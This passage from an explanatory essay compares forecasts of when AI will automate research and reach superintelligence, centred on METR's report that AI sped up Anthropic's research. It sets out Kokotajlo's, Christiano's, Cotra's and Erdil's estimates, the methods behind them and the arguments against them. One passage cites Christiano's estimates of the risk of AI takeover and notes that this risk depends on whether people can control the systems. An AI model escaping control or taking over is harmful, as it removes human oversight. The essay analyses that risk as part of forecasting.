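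The nearer date moved more because it required several fast steps in a row. To meet it, AI would probably have to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. The length of tasks it could do this reliably would have to double every 96 days, which Greenblatt thought had a 25% chance. After that, he expected AI to need more than a year to take over research engineering, and perhaps 3 to 18 months to take over the rest of the research.

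One reader asked whether Greenblatt had overreacted to a single model, GPT-5, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap rather than impressive. Greenblatt replied in a comment (Redwood Research, 2025) that most of the change in his forecast came from the whole year's results, and that GPT-5 was just the occasion for writing about them.

Progress then sped up. Greenblatt had expected horizons to double about every 170 days, which implied a horizon of about six hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was 12 hours, though with a very wide margin of error. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a machine-written summary of what appears to be a later post by Greenblatt, puts the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 30%. If the summary is accurate, he had more than reversed his 2025 change.

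### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a future in which AI begins to greatly speed up AI research in 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year, though many readers took it as the median. The median was later because this change might take decades, so the possible dates stretch much further after 2027 than before it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gave Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and suggested treating the scenario as faster than about 80% of the futures the group considered possible.

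In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI passes human level in mid-2027, about 27 months after the scenario was published. At 65% of that pace, this would take about 42 months, until autumn 2028.

That average combined very different results. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, pointed out that AI's help to workers had reached only 17% of the predicted level, while AI companies' revenue had reached 80%. Benchmark scores and data centre construction had kept the average up. According to a reply to the article, revenue later overtook the prediction. The low figure for help to workers mattered most, because the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development.

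The group had already pushed its dates back by then. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point. In January, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported new dates of the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything.

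Kokotajlo's personal forecasts for 2025 and 2026 show how often the dates moved, though the group also changed the event it was forecasting.

| When he made it | Event | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI rapidly improves itself | median 2028 |
| around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder | median late 2029 |
| spring 2026 | Automated Coder | median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
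| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | probably in 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says an Automated Coder exists once a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists once a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Because these are different milestones, the clearest comparison is between the last two rows, which concern the same event and are only three months apart. In August, the AI Futures Project said its timelines were only slightly shorter than before.

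### The November forecast

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called METR's report the biggest single reason for the change. METR reported a twofold speed-up and attributed 80% of it to AI, which they took to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. That put the real world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The part of the scenario that had been furthest behind schedule in February was now ahead, although METR had measured it differently.

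All the authors now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They calculated dates by several methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| extend employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
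| extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| extend the growth in research speed per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| keep only the runs of the group's own model that match METR's result | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments are worth doing. The methods all depend heavily on information from Anthropic, so an error in that information could skew the results of several of them in the same direction.

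For the last row, the group ran its model many times with different assumptions, kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress about 1.7-fold by November 2026, and looked at when those runs reached the milestone. This is a reasonable use of Bayes' rule, but few runs were left. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, which predicted the fastest progress, had put the chance of a speed-up this large below 4%. If the model lacks the real cause of the acceleration, selecting among its runs can't add it. The group investigated what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. It also got later dates when it further required the runs to have a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

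METR's range runs from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. The same 80% share would make AI's own contribution 1.2-fold at the low end and 2.4-fold at the high end. The lower figure is within the range Greenblatt had expected for 2026, so it would have given him little reason to change his dates.

### Other reactions to METR's report

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra recalled predicting in January that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours. She was surprised when Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours within weeks.

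After METR's report on Anthropic, Cotra wrote that a "naive extrapolation" led to superintelligence within a year, on the condition that the acceleration compounds: faster research produces better AI, which makes research faster still. She had not seen the unredacted report. Her one-year figure extrapolates a trend and is not necessarily the date she considers most likely.

In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development did not slow. He thought the risk of AI taking over in that time was nearer 10% than 1%. The lectures in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) give a much higher takeover risk of about 50%, but that figure assumes people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, and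 it has no one-year limit. Takeover also depends on whether people can control the systems, so a change in this risk need not reflect a change in timelines. Christiano was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI.

Zvi Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised, because employees of the AI companies had been saying for some time that their research was speeding up, and Anthropic's September estimate had indicated the same. He made only small changes to his forecast because he had already made the large ones. He thought that anyone who changed their forecast a lot in November was probably right to do so, but must have made a mistake earlier.

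Mowshowitz's criticism is strongest for the weeks just before the report. A forecaster who in August put the chance of a multiplier of 1.7 below 4% should have raised that chance after learning in September that Anthropic's estimate was at least 1.5. The criticism is less fair for earlier in the year, when much of the evidence was employees' opinions of their own productivity, which METR's experiments had shown to be unreliable. Mowshowitz himself put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

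### Forecasters who expect later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts along with superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus asks its users about the "weakly general" AI described earlier and about a more demanding "general" AI, which must also be able to assemble a model car from instructions.

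Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed his forecasts with Kokotajlo in podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Patel gave his own forecasts in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | AI can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
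| Christiano | Nov 2026 | superintelligence | about 33% within a year, without a slowdown |
| Patel | Nov 2026 | superintelligence | expected by 2030 |
| Erdil | Nov 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | about 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Nov 2026 | full automation | median 2040 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | weakly general AI | median August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | general AI | median October 2032 |
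| Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | its definition of AGI | median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | its definition of AGI | median 2047, if before 2100 |

The Institute's dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century. The panel's median probability that it will was 80%, so its overall probability of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%. These forecasts and Metaculus's were made before METR's report, and it is unclear how much the report would have changed them.

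The Metaculus median for general AI had been 2031 at the end of 2024, so it moved later even as test scores rose greatly. Each month that passes without AGI removes the earliest possible dates from a forecast, which moves the median later unless evidence of faster progress offsets the change. Better scores in mathematics and programming are also weak evidence that AI can assemble a model car.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared earlier forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute also says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert expects too little progress. This is a good reason to distrust the panel's near-term forecasts of test scores, but a weaker reason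 to reject the 2050 date, because someone can underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be right that professional work is much harder.

Some critics disagree with forecasters about more basic questions than the speed of progress. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* reports that Gary Marcus denied in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). If LeCun is right, extending the trend in language models won't give a date for human-level intelligence, because reaching it will require a different kind of system.

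### Which event are they forecasting?

Some of these forecasts could be right at the same time, since a company could automate its AI research in 2027 even if a few occupations were not automated until 2050. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on another target, "powerful AI", which he describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to use a computer as a remote worker does.

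But definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Lifland and colleagues expect only a short delay between automating AI research and automating all white-collar work, since they give full white-collar automation at least a 35% chance before 2028. If a company hands its AI research over to AI in 2027, they would expect the same systems, or their immediate successors, to master law, accounting and management within months. Someone who agrees with the panel's median would expect progress in those occupations to remain slow even then, perhaps because the occupations offer less data or slower feedback.

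Medians can also make two people look further apart than they are. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. Yet when Patel asked how likely AI was to be better than any human expert before 2029, Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo said over 50%. They agreed that even 20% was high enough for governments to need a plan.

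### Do tasks with clear answers stand for the rest?

METR limited its conclusion about Anthropic to well-specified tasks, but the early forecasts assume that progress on these tasks will carry over to work that is harder to score. In support of this assumption, Christiano argued that AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than were made in the previous decade, and that machine learning could see a similar surge (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power, but companies are also investing far more in automating it.

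Ramez Naam's post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says influential forecasts predict that as soon as 2027, AI will complete tasks that take people years. He thinks forecasters should now use data from real work instead of benchmarks, because the agents inside OpenAI and Google did far worse on real work than benchmarks implied. Patel accepts part of this criticism and has long argued that models are less productive because they learn poorly on the job, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030.

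OpenAI's real tasks offer a way to test this in 2027. Naam estimates that in October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 80% of tasks that take people about 16 minutes. By the end of 2027, that length would reach about three hours if it doubled every four months, but only about 36 minutes if it doubled once a year. People who expect AGI soon would expect something like three hours, while Naam's argument suggests a result closer to 36 minutes.

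Marcus has a bet on this question with Miles Brundage, the policy researcher who studied AlphaGo's progress. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and writing a Pulitzer-quality book. Several have no automatic scoring, so a win for Brundage would be hard to dismiss as success at well-specified problems. A narrow loss would be less informative, because a few of the tasks may be too hard for most people who could do the jobs that AGI definitions cover.

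### Does AI's help to research compound?

Erdil considers his main disagreement with Kokotajlo and Christiano to be about a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed supply of computing power and data, and each improvement makes the next one come faster. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

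A simple calculation shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose Anthropic needed two years' worth of progress at its old rate to double its pace, and that the pace stays constant until the next doubling.

| Progress needed for each further doubling | From 2 to 4 times the old pace | From 4 to 8 times | From 8 to 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same as before | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
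| twice as much each time | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| four times as much each time | 48 months | 96 months | 192 months |

In the top row, the delays shrink so fast that any number of doublings would take less than two years in total. If the pace rises smoothly instead of in steps, the limit is about 17 months, close to Cotra's extrapolation. In the middle row, growth is fast and steady, without an explosion, and in the bottom row the acceleration fades. Anthropic's record contains only one doubling, which isn't enough to show which row is right.

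The three rows should diverge during 2027. Anthropic's index was rising by about 29 points a year in October 2026. By late 2027, that rate should approach 60 points a year if the top row is right, but should still be well below 60 if either of the other rows is right.

Mother Jones reported that OpenAI's November study found only a small increase in the company's rate of progress on a similar measure, although many of its researchers used AI heavily. A second test is whether OpenAI's rate also rises clearly in 2027, as it should if AI's help compounds. People who expect little compounding can point out that Anthropic may have been catching up, and would expect Anthropic's rate to fall back towards OpenAI's.

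One wrong growth rate can make a forecast far too low or too high. According to a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, an earlier forecast by Cotra and Tom Davidson predicted spending on AI and the price of computing power fairly well, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement, and 200% to a 243-fold one.

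### How much should hidden evidence count?

The public report leaves out most of what persuaded METR, so readers have to decide how much to trust METR's judgement. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who found the report alarming, also wanted far more concrete evidence.

Suppose two readers each put the probability that AI had greatly sped up Anthropic's research at 30%. One thinks METR was four times as likely to reach its conclusion if the speedup was real as if it was not, and moves to 63%. The other suspects that working closely with Anthropic influenced METR, thinks the conclusion was only twice as likely, and moves to 46%. A third reader, who already believed the companies and started at 80%, would agree with the first reader's ratio of four and move to 94%, but would find the report much less surprising, as Mowshowitz did.

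According to Mother Jones, one of the report's four authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules so that a person in that position would have to withdraw from the work. The magazine also reports that none of METR's staff held shares in Anthropic at the time, but METR has acknowledged that some have strong social ties to people at AI companies. These facts are a reason for some caution about the ratio, though they don't show that the findings are wrong.

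Some of the hidden evidence may become public in 2027. If Anthropic releases the models that METR knew only from the company's own scores, outsiders can test them. Readers who trust the assessment would expect those models to do about as well on independent tests as Anthropic's index suggested, and later models to continue the steeper trend, while those who doubt it would expect smaller gains outside Anthropic's own benchmarks. Anthropic's promised analysis of its progress could also show whether the missing details support METR's 80% figure.
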